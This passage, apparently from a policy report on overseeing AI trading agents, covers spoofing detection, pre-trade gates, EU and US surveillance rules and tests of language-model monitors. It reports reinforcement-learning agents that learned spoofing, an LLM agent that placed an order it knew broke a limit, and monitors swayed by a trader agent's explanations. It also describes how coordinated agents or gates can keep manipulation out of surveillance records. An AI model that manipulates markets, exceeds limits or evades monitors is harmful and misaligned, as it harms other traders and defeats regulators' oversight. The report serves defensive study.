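Under the first method, a $100 gain with a spoofing score of 0.9 counted as $10. The second method changed how the agent chose its actions. The agent normally picks at random, giving each action a weight of *e* raised to its estimated long-run reward. Byrd multiplied each estimate by one minus the spoofing score that the action would produce. If placing another bid has an estimate of 3 and doing nothing has an estimate of 2, the agent would normally choose the bid 73% of the time. If the bid would bring the spoofing score to 0.9 and doing nothing would leave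 it at 0, the chance falls to 15%.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score | Average daily loss per fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner without guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with adjusted rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which lost less.)

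Both methods cut the spoofing score by about 90% or more and eliminated the learner's rare but very large losses. Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. However, Byrd defines spoofing in these experiments as a high score from the recognizer, and the last column gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. The fast traders, which false orders mislead, still lost about 50 times as much to the guided learners as to the honest strategy. Some of the guided learners' extra profit could have come from honest limit orders, which the honest strategy didn't use. But the learners may also have spoofed occasionally, or in ways that the recognizer scored low.

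The formulas also have two weaknesses. Multiplying a reward by a number between 0 and 1 can never turn it into a loss. The unguided learner earned more than 100 times as much as the honest strategy, so the recognizer would have to give its spoofing a score above 0.99 before honest trading paid better. In the second formula, multiplying a negative estimate by a small number brings it closer to zero, which makes the agent more likely to choose a suspicious action. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to choose its size.

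Byrd acknowledges that this guidance can only inhibit behavior that the recognizer detects, and recommends using several detectors together. Even several detectors might miss manipulation by agents that cooperate. *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024) extended the experiment to agents that share their plans before trading. One agent could place the false bids while another sells the shares, so neither record contains the whole pattern. To find it, an exchange would have to test combinations of accounts, and 20 accounts have about a million combinations. A developer has a much easier task because it knows which agents it is training together, so it can score their combined orders and apply the penalty to all of them.

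### Limits that a program can check exactly

Some limits don't need a detector. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained a program to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. It wasn't allowed to trade more than 10% of either exchange's volume in a minute, offer shares too far below the best bid, or trade with itself. Software can check the first two limits using only an order's size and price and some market data, which leaves almost no room for dispute.

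The reward was based on implementation shortfall, with a penalty for breaking a limit. A filter between the agent and the exchanges also corrected any order that broke a limit. If the agent tried to sell 15% of the volume, the filter reduced the order to 10%. The agent still received the penalty for the order it had proposed, so that it would learn to propose smaller ones.

| Strategy | Average cost, in basis points | Highest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
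|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with the filter | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Trained agent without the filter | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Schedule that follows expected volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal amounts every minute | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0 |

Complying with the rules cost 0.1 basis points, or $50 on a $5 million order, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tightening the cap to 5% of volume raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points, while relaxing it from 10% to 50% saved only about 0.3 basis points.

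Borjigin and He also designed an audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A firm could use such a proof to show a regulator that every order in its log stayed within the limits, without disclosing its strategy. They only checked the logs directly and passed them to a mock verifier, without generating actual proofs. A real proof would cover only the orders in the log, so the regulator would need another way to confirm that the log was complete.

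The experiment is a much weaker test of conduct rules than of trading limits. The agent only sold, so it could not have traded with itself, and none of the limits concerned spoofing. A filter that checks each order's size and price would have allowed the false 40-lot order if it stayed under the volume cap.

In some runs, Borjigin and He switched the filter off partway through the day. Although the agent had received penalties for excessive orders throughout 4,000 simulated days of training, in one run it soon tried to sell about 20% of a minute's volume when trading picked up. The zero in the table therefore reflects the filter more than anything the agent had learned. The penalty may have been too small. It was half a cent per unit of violation, so if the units were shares, exceeding the cap by 200 shares cost the agent $1, while selling those shares for one cent more each earned it $2.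 Developers who use both a penalty and a filter should also test the agent in a simulator with the filter off and report the two violation rates separately.

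## Checks that block orders before they reach the market

Borjigin and He's selling program stayed within its volume cap mainly because a filter corrected its orders. Brokers already run similar automatic checks on customers' orders, partly because the law requires them. A gate made up of such checks uses only information about the order, the account and the market, so it works equally well on a carefully trained agent, a badly trained one and one that a customer connects from outside. But the legally required checks mostly guard against mistakes and unaffordable orders. A firm that wants a gate to prevent manipulation has to add its own checks, and these can make an agent's surveillance record look clean whatever the agent tries to do.

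### What the law requires

The main US rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that isn't registered as an exchange). Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, orders with inappropriate prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers computer-generated orders and market makers' quotes, but not futures contracts. The rule may also not cover a retail order that a market maker fills from its own inventory, because that order never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system.

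The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the rule, explains that brokers should count orders when they enter them, because losses can build up too fast to wait for fills. If a customer has a $10,000 limit and $8,000 of unfilled buy orders, the broker's check should reject a new $3,000 buy order even though the customer hasn't bought anything yet. The broker may discount unfilled orders if a reasonable model shows that few of them will fill, which helps market makers. Discounting is riskier with a language-model agent, whose fill rate could change suddenly when its instructions change.

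The broker must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and orders that break rules that can be met only before an order is entered, such as trading halts and some short-selling rules. The front-running procedure described earlier would fit among these checks, since it temporarily puts a security off limits. The SEC treats surveillance for manipulation as a post-trade task. That makes sense for spoofing, because when a 40-lot offer arrives, the small purchase and the cancellation haven't happened yet.

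In the EU, the main rule for investment firms that trade by algorithm is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic if a computer chooses an order's price, size or timing, even if a person approves the order before it is sent. A firm's AI agent would therefore still be trading algorithmically if it asked a person to confirm every trade.

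| Limit | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital at risk | Required | Required |
| Price of an order | Required | Required |
| Size of an order | Required | Required, by value and by quantity |
| Duplicate orders | Required | Not listed |
| Number of messages sent | Not listed | Required |
| Repeated executions of one strategy | Not listed | Required |
| Size of the position | Not listed | Required before deployment |
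| Total quantity resting in the book | Not listed | Not listed |
| Trades with oneself | Not listed | Not listed |
| Share of orders canceled | Not listed | Not listed |

Neither rule gives numbers for its limits. SEC staff leave the credit limit to the broker's business judgment, but expect the broker to show why it chose that limit and how it restricts the customer's exposure. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to consider the risks of trading signals from AI, including generative AI. In the UK, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run their own price and size limits, so a mistaken order may have to pass both the firm's checks and the venue's. The last three limits in the table are the most relevant to spoofing and self-matching, and both rules leave them to firms.

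### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold and let them continue. Firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

An error at Citigroup shows why the difference matters. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares on May 2, 2022, but typed the amount into the field for the number of units and created orders worth $444 billion. The system showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled down. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. The trader overrode all the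 soft blocks, and the other $196 billion went to the next system. Controls there stopped most of those orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the orders 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, which the FCA considered too high, and no hard limit on the total.

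A language model would at least read all 711 warnings, but it might still override them. An agent receives a soft block as text from a tool, like the warnings that Robinhood's order-review tool returns. In *ReguSim*, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked out that a price was over the limit and placed the order anyway. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. That might make a person stop and think, but it takes an agent almost no effort. A soft block on an agent's order should therefore pause the order until a person has looked at it, and any limit that the agent must never exceed should be a hard block.

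RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorizes it. The agent shouldn't have a tool that lets it authorize these orders.

### How a gate checks an order

The gate that Nandi and colleagues built for their simulated exchange includes several checks the law doesn't require. Suppose other traders' best bid is $50.00 and their best offer is $50.03, with 10 lots waiting at each price, so typical depth is 10. An agent's account owns 85 lots and is bidding for 10 more at $50.01. Each example below starts from this situation and uses the study's default limits.

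1. The gate checks the position limit of 100 lots. The agent asks to buy 8 lots at $50.00. If both of its bids filled, it would own 103 lots, so the gate rejects the order.
2. It limits each order to twice typical depth, or 20 lots. An offer of 40 lots at $50.03 fails.
3. It allows resting orders at no more than two prices on each side. If the agent has offers at $50.03 and $50.04, it can't add one at $50.05.
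4. It caps the total quantity resting on each side, also at 20 lots. If the agent splits its 40-lot offer into four orders of 10, the first two pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total to 30.
5. It prevents self-matches. An order to sell 5 lots at $50.01 fails, because the only bid at that price is the agent's own.
6. It applies a cancellation throttle. If the account has entered at least 20 orders in the past 30 minutes and canceled more than 90% of them, the gate rejects new orders. It always accepts cancellations, since otherwise the agent could be stuck with orders it no longer wants.

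In Nandi and colleagues' study, the per-order gate checks size, prices and self-matches. The aggregate gate also caps total quantity. The position limit applies in every session, including those with no gate.

Like the combined-size test, the cap on total quantity deals with split orders. Nandi and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly displays six orders of 10 lots and trades 2 lots on the other side. The program did exactly as well with the per-order gate as with no gate, but the cap turned its average gain into a loss. In that test, however, prices responded only when the order book was heavily weighted to one side. When they instead used price responses estimated from Microsoft and Intel shares, the cap removed only about half of what the program gained from moving the price.

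ESMA has a similar concern about algorithms that slice a large order into small ones. It considers limits on the small orders insufficient and expects firms to also check the original order and the running total.

### Two language models behind the gate

Nandi and colleagues tested the gates in 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute the model received the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with its next orders. In half of the sessions it had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and in the other half it had to act as a market maker while keeping its position within 30 lots, long or short. Half of the prompts described only the task, and the rest added a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

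Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task, but an agent that only buys, like the buy-only programs mentioned earlier, can hardly trigger the tests, so the market-making sessions are more informative. In the table, two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, so they measure how much the model traded as a market maker.

| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills, in lots |
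|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
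| Haiku | With reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every alert was a self-match. These were probably oversights, since a self-match doesn't help a market maker do its task. With the reminder in the prompt, Sonnet matched with itself less often, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely matched with itself even without the reminder, and adding it cut Haiku's fills by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. A developer who adds a reminder to the prompt should therefore test it separately on each model.

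The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Sonnet often quoted at several prices, and the limit of two prices per side caused 63 of its 89 rejections. Self-match prevention caused 16, and the cap on total quantity caused 9. A firm worried only about self-matches could probably drop the two-price limit and recover much of the lost trading, although rejection counts don't measure how many fills each check prevented.

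The study doesn't show that these models never spoof. Nandi and colleagues tested two models from one company with their reasoning turned off, using one wording for each prompt and market scenarios of their own design. The comparisons leave out the roughly 7% of sessions in which the simulator couldn't read a reply. The prompts set ordinary tasks, without the pressure that agents faced in the insider-trading experiments. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design trading schedules that would evade the tests, it refused in all 240 rounds, but they tried only one prompt. The main study cost $18.60 in model fees, so a broker could easily afford to repeat it with more prompts on every model it offers.

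### Why the gate guarantees zero alerts

The gates eliminated the alerts, but that would have been certain before the first session. Self-match prevention rejects every order that would trade with the account's own, so a test for self-matches can never find one. With all the aggregate gate's checks switched on, the other three order-pattern tests can't raise an alert either:

| Order-pattern test | Most that the gate lets through | Needed for an alert |
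|---|---|---|
| Large single order | 2 times typical depth | 3 times typical depth |
| Several price levels | 2 prices on one side | 3 prices on one side |
| Combined size | 2 times typical depth | 3 times typical depth |
| Self-match | None | One |

If typical depth stays at 10 lots, the combined-size test needs at least 30 lots on one side, and the gate never lets the agent have more than 20. The guarantee holds even if depth changes during the session, as Nandi and colleagues prove. Suppose depth is 10 when the agent offers 15 lots, then rises to 20 when it offers another 25. The cap is now 40 lots, so the gate accepts the second order. The test uses the largest depth at which the agent entered any order in the group, so it needs 60 lots. The agent has 40, and fills or cancellations can only reduce that. In general:

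*total resting ≤ 2 × depth at the latest order ≤ 2 × largest depth < 3 × largest depth*

No agent behind this gate can trigger an alert, because the firm set the gate at 2 and the test at 3. Suppose one agent tries to enter a false 40-lot order 50 times a day, and another never does. Both finish the day with no alerts, and other traders are equally safe from their 40-lot orders. But the first agent could do harm if the customer moved it to a broker without this gate, or if a software update switched off one of the checks.

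### Logging rejected orders

An auditor can distinguish these two agents only if the broker records the orders it rejected, because the exchange never received them. For each attempt, the log should include the order, its time, the agent's other open orders, the market depth, the check that failed and what the agent did next. Nandi and colleagues recorded attempts, so they know that the aggregate gate blocked 16 self-matches by Sonnet.

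EU rules already cover part of this. Under RTS 6, firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market must record the clients' orders, the alerts from their monitoring systems and any changes to their filters. ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control triggers and to have a procedure for repeated triggers. The counts should be separate for each check, because a total of 89 rejections for Sonnet would look alarming even though most came from ordinary quoting at several prices.

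An agent's response to a rejection can also show whether it accepts the limit. If the gate rejects a 40-lot offer and the agent offers 20 lots instead, it has accepted the limit. If it keeps trying to get the other 20 lots into the book in smaller pieces, it may be trying to get around the limit. ESMA says traders must not be able to get around a hard block. But a trader who really wants to sell 40 lots might also split the order, so the auditor still has to find out whether the agent wanted to sell.

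The log can't fully replace a test with the gate off. An agent may change its orders after one is rejected, so its logged attempts don't show what it would have done without the gate. As with Borjigin and He's filter, the auditor also needs a simulator run without the conduct checks. Sonnet's trading raised an alert in 12 of 60 sessions without the gate and in none with it, and the ungated result is a much better measure of its tendency to match with itself. A surveillance team could also set the thresholds of its live tests below the gate's limits, for instance at 1.5 times depth when the gate's cap is 2 times depth. The tests could then still raise alerts, but they would also flag more honest orders.

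### Comparing detectors

Tests can also fail to raise alerts because they are too narrow. In all 2,400 test sessions, the fixed order-pattern tests missed strategies that an automated search had found. Nandi and colleagues then tried two other detectors on the same sessions. One was the ratio of submissions and cancellations to fills described earlier. The other was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that they trained to recognize manipulation from seven features of a session, such as the share of displayed quantity that the account canceled.

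| Detector | Searched strategies flagged | False alerts on a large market maker | False alerts on four other honest programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four order-pattern tests | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of messages to fills | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Trained model | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the above | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

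The trained model scored perfectly, but it might miss other types of manipulation. It learned from random strategies of the same type as those in the test, and it relied most on a feature that happened to separate them from the honest programs. Using all the detectors together caught nothing that the trained model had missed and produced more false alerts.

The gate also reduced how much these strategies gained from moving the price, even though no test flagged them. In a comparison of the best results from several searches, a cap of twice typical depth reduced the gain by roughly 40%, and a cap equal to typical depth reduced it by about 60% to 67%. These figures are rough because Nandi and colleagues picked the best results after seeing the test scores. The stricter cap also stops honest trading, so it isn't clearly the better choice.

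### The cost to market makers

If typical depth is 10 lots and the cap is set to the same size, a market maker that quotes 12 lots at a time can't enter any orders. In the simulations, the stricter cap almost entirely stopped the market makers with large quotes from trading. A program that was buying on a schedule also completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

The looser cap of twice typical depth did much less harm. By itself, it had no detectable effect on the profit of a large market maker that updated its quotes often. Another market maker, which left its quotes in the book for longer, traded 31% less, but its profit didn't detectably change and it held a smaller inventory. Judging a cap by lost volume can therefore overstate its harm.

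The cancellation throttle reduced the large market maker's trading volume more than any other check. In hour-long sessions with the aggregate gate and the throttle, the market maker traded an average of 74 lots, compared with 301 without a gate. In the shorter sessions, switching off only the throttle restored almost all of the lost volume.

This can happen to the market maker described earlier, which keeps six quotes and replaces them whenever the price moves. Suppose it cancels its old quotes before entering new ones, and none has filled yet. By the fourth price move, it has canceled all 24 of its orders, so the gate rejects the new quotes. At 500 price moves a day, that is about three minutes after the opening. The market maker can't quote again until enough of those orders are more than 30 minutes old, and then it can be blocked again.

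An agent that builds a portfolio for a retail customer rarely needs to cancel orders this often, so its broker could keep both the throttle and the stricter cap. A market-making agent needs the looser cap and no throttle on its share of cancellations. The message limit that RTS 6 requires would suit it better. The six-quote market maker sends about 15 messages a minute, so a limit of 100 a minute wouldn't affect it but would still stop an agent stuck in a loop of placing and canceling orders.

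## Surveillance and records after the trade

A spoofing pattern is complete only once the trader has canceled the order, so catching it depends largely on surveillance after the trade. A surveillance system searches finished orders for suspicious patterns and passes alerts to analysts, who decide whether to report the trader. The EU prescribes this process in some detail, while the US focuses more on collecting every order in one database. Neither approach records much about how an AI agent decided to trade.

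### What EU firms must watch and report

Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues and anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions, including brokers, to report suspicious orders to the regulator without delay. The European Union specifies that venues must also report suspicious cancellations and changes. Under the UK's version of the chapter, *Inside information, insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information and market manipulation*, the reports go to the FCA.

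The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires firms to monitor all the orders they receive or pass on, and it defines an order to include every quote, change and cancellation. Their systems must produce alerts and allow analysis of orders, including rejected ones, which probably covers orders that a broker's own checks blocked. Trading venues also need software that can replay the order book. Every firm must audit and review its arrangements at least once a year.

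A firm may pay another company to analyze the data and generate alerts, but the firm remains fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to judge the service. A broker that uses another company's language model as a monitor would presumably have to meet these conditions. It also couldn't rely on the model alone, because the regulation requires an appropriate level of human analysis.

Firms shouldn't report every alert. The European Commission expects them to assess each case and to report only a reasonable suspicion based on facts.

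### One alert from order to report

Suppose the agent that placed the 40-lot sell order trades through an EU broker. That evening, the broker's surveillance program runs the order-pattern tests on the day's orders, and the large-order test raises an alert. The alert lists the account, the two orders, the fill and the cancellation.

The next morning, an analyst replays the order book and looks for an innocent reason for the cancellation, but there was no news about the company. The account has held the same 4,000 shares for months. On 12 earlier occasions, it offered all of them for sale just before a small purchase and withdrew the offer just after. The analyst concludes that the suspicion is reasonable, and the broker fills in the Commission's template. The report identifies the customer, describes each order and cancellation with its time, and explains the suspicion. It can also compare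 the size of the orders with the customer's usual order size over the past 12 months.

The template has a field for "the person that actually placed the order" but none for a model or its instructions. The broker can still attach any document it considers relevant, which could include the agent's prompt.

The broker can't wait for a 14th episode to strengthen the case, because delaying a report to add more orders breaks the rule on timing. It also can't let the customer find out about the report, so the analyst takes a risk by asking the agent why it canceled, since the customer may be able to read the conversation. The analyst could avoid this risk by questioning a saved copy of the agent in a separate session, as long as the copy doesn't write to the original's memory.

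The analyst might instead find that the customer is a market maker with 60 surplus lots and that the company announced a large contract at 10:00:19. The analyst would then close the alert, but the broker would have to keep the analysis for five years, along with the reasons for not reporting. One reason to keep these files is that several closed alerts may look suspicious together. If they do, the broker must report the old orders and explain the delay.

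### The US audit trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that tracks orders in US stocks and listed options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report to the CAT when they receive or originate an order, and each time it is routed, changed, cancelled or executed. Firms attach identifiers to the order at each step, and the CAT links them so that a regulator can follow the order from one firm to the next. No other source gives regulators order-level data across markets. The CAT was originally expected to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

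The consolidated audit trail has limits that matter for trading agents. It doesn't cover futures, so a case like Coscia's would depend on other data. It also no longer collects customers' names, addresses or years of birth, so regulators who need to identify who was behind an order have to use other sources, such as an older system for requesting data from brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved shorter data retention and less processing to save money, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

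On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT by rescinding Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA to operate it (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or its designee, and Congress would fund the system. Firms would also have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and keep synchronization logs for three years (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

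The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks an order from the time it is created. The reported events show that an agent offered 40 lots and when it canceled them, but not which model it used, what it had just read, or what its customer had told it to do.

### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation is presumably rare compared with honest trading, so even a good detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose 1 trading session in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector flags 95% of manipulative sessions and 5% of honest ones. In 100,000 sessions, it produces these alerts:

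| Type of session | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 4,995 |

There are about 50 false alerts for each true one. An analyst who opens an alert has less than a 2% chance of finding manipulation:

*chance = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.9%*

At ten minutes each, the 5,090 alerts would take about 850 hours to review.

Catching more of the manipulative sessions would hardly change this ratio. A detector that flagged all 100 would still raise 50 false alerts for each true one. Cutting the false-alert rate from 5% to 0.1% would bring the ratio down to about one to one. The ratio also depends on how common manipulation is. If 1 session in 100 were manipulative, the original detector would raise only about five false alerts for each true one. Nobody knows well how common manipulation really is, because undetected manipulation doesn't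 appear in the statistics.

A broker could require a second detector to confirm each alert. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first, and their errors were independent, about 90 true alerts and 250 false ones would remain. But two detectors that use the same order record will often make the same mistake. For example, both will flag an honest market maker that replaces its quotes soon after small fills. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the account's inventory, the news or the agent's instructions.

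Agents that share a model can also cause a sudden rise in false alerts. If an update made thousands of customers' agents cancel their orders slightly sooner, they could all start triggering the same test on the same morning.

### Rules, statistics and language models

| Detector | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Orders, fills, cancellations and market prices | An alert and the condition that triggered it | Misses orders just below a threshold and flags market makers that fit the pattern |
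| Statistical detector | Figures computed from the orders, plus labeled examples for training | A score | Misses types of manipulation that its training examples didn't include |
| Language-model monitor | Order records and written rules, and possibly news or the trader's explanation | A verdict with written reasons | Blames the wrong account, or reacts to names, wording and excuses |

Fixed rules are the easiest to defend to a regulator because an analyst can recompute every alert. Statistical detectors can combine weak signals that no single threshold would catch, though the one Nandi and colleagues trained also flagged 15% of an honest market maker's sessions. Language models are useful mainly because they can read material that doesn't fit into a table, such as a social media post published between a purchase and a sale. Under the EU regulation, surveillance systems should be able to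 produce alerts from predefined parameters, so a language model probably works best alongside fixed rules.

### *ReguSim*'s surveillance tests

Besides its trading experiment, *ReguSim* tested four language models as monitors on 900 marked records from 225 artificial scenarios. Half of the marked records belonged to one of five types of manipulation:

- Wash trading, where the same account buys and sells to create activity.
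- Spoofing, with large canceled orders.
- Pump-and-dump schemes.
- Churning, which here means repeatedly turning over the same holdings.
- Marking the close, which means trading near the end of a period to influence the closing price.

The monitor received the marked record and up to four records on either side, each with its time, account, price, quantity and any available order status. It had to determine whether the marked record was part of the manipulation. In one case, a small purchase by account B appeared among repeated 300-share trades by account A. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable cleared B, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged it for wash trading.

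The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that were manipulative) and recall (the share of manipulative records that the monitor flagged):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

If a monitor flags 120 records, including 90 of the 100 manipulative ones, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is about 82%. The table's percentages are averages over groups of records, so the formula doesn't exactly reproduce the overall figures.

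| Monitor | F1, spoofing | F1, pump-and-dump | F1, all five types | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6 | 36.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.9 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 76.7 |
| Claude Fable | 83.5 | 45.5 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 59.5 | 91.7 |
| Fixed rules | 83.4 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| Trained statistical detector | 100.0 | 76.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

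Claude Fable and Kimi have nearly the same F1 score, but they would create very different workloads because Kimi found more of the manipulation and also flagged many more records that contained none.

The statistical detector, a logistic regression using 17 features of the same visible records, beat every language model by at least 18 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because it trained on 900 labeled examples from other scenarios while the language models got none. The labels also depended partly on facts missing from the visible records, such as where the artificial trading period ended, and a trained detector can learn regularities that make up for this. Its perfect score on spoofing suggests that the artificial spoofers were fairly similar to each other, so it might do much worse on real ones. Still, a firm with good labeled data has little reason to use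 a language model for patterns it can describe in numbers. Giving the language models the same 17 features didn't consistently help them, and Claude Fable got slightly worse.

The scores in the table come from tests with neutral account names. When the names revealed each account's role, F1 was higher by 8 percentage points for Astra, 10 for Kimi, 14 for Claude Fable and 18 for DeepSeek, although the trades were identical. Real manipulators don't label their accounts, so a firm should test monitors with neutral names. One rewrite of the prompt that left the evidence unchanged also lowered Claude Fable's F1 by 8 points.

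These precision figures depend on half of the records being manipulative. Claude Fable's results imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records. If only 1 record in 1,000 were manipulative, that would mean about 330 false alerts for each true one, compared with about 106 for the statistical detector. Ordinary trading may be easier to clear than the innocent records in this test, some of which sat next to manipulation. But a language model with a similar error rate couldn't screen every order at a large broker. It could be more useful for sorting alerts raised by cheaper detectors.

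### Checking the order before the excuse

An agent's own explanation is extra information that a monitor could use, but it can mislead. *ReguSim* measured this by asking the same four models to audit 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed in earlier trading sessions. The simulator had rejected half of them and accepted the rest. The table shows how often each monitor wrongly approved a rejected order, depending on what it saw.

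| Monitor | Rules, account and order | Plus the trader's explanation | Plus the explanation and an instruction to check | Plus the explanation and the simulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw no explanation, 19 when it read the trader's reasoning and claim of compliance, and 2 when the prompt also told it to check the order. It never rejected a good order in these three conditions. For the other monitors, the effects of the explanation and the instruction were too small to distinguish from chance, and Kimi did slightly better with the explanation. The result is therefore clear for only one model, but a broker can't know in advance whether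 its own monitor will behave like Claude Fable.

A sensible precaution is to have the monitor check the order before it reads the explanation. The monitor would first see only the rules, the account and the order, with an instruction to check each limit, and would record a verdict. It would then read the explanation. It could add new concerns at that point, but a person would review any change from "reject" to "accept". *ReguSim* didn't test this two-step design, and when Claude Fable wasn't given the simulator's decision, it did best with the explanation and the checking instruction together. The instruction may therefore matter more than what the monitor reads first, but using both takes little extra work.

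Checking whether an account can cover an order, or whether the order exceeds a borrowing limit, shouldn't depend on a language model. Every order the monitors wrongly approved failed one of these checks, and an ordinary program can do both exactly if it has the account data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 14% of the bad orders even after seeing that the simulator had rejected them, so the software should enforce the simulator's rejections whatever the monitor concludes.

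For spoofing, the explanation is still useful because the monitor can check it. If the market maker's agent writes that it canceled because of a news report at 10:00:19, the monitor can look for the report in the news feed and leave the alert open if it isn't there.

### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators are also starting to use AI for surveillance. In October 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The CFTC also scheduled a public forum for October 28 on autonomous trading agents in derivatives markets and how to oversee them (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026). (The US administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Selig promised a "grounded" approach to such agents and asked the industry for advice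 (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

A regulator can see patterns that no single broker can, such as false bids placed through one firm and sales made through another. But it would search far more trading than any broker does, so the base-rate problem would produce more false alerts, and each one that led to an inquiry would take up an innocent firm's time and leave it with legal fees. The CFTC's system could help choose which cases to investigate, but proving spoofing by a trading agent would also require records of how the agent decided.

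### What an auditable agent has to record

The tests for front-running, an order's purpose and compliance with a gate's limits all require more than a record of the orders that reached the market. The table lists what an agent's audit record should contain and how far current rules require it.

| Record | Use in an audit | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Rerunning the agent under the same conditions | EU firms that trade by algorithm must record material changes to their software; not among the CAT's events |
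| Instructions from the customer, broker and developer | Showing what people asked for | Rules on keeping business communications may cover the customer's messages to the broker |
| Information received, with times | Showing what the agent knew when it traded | No general requirement in the surveillance rules |
| Attempted orders | Showing what the agent tried to do | EU firms must monitor every order they receive; US brokers must record customers' orders whether or not they execute |
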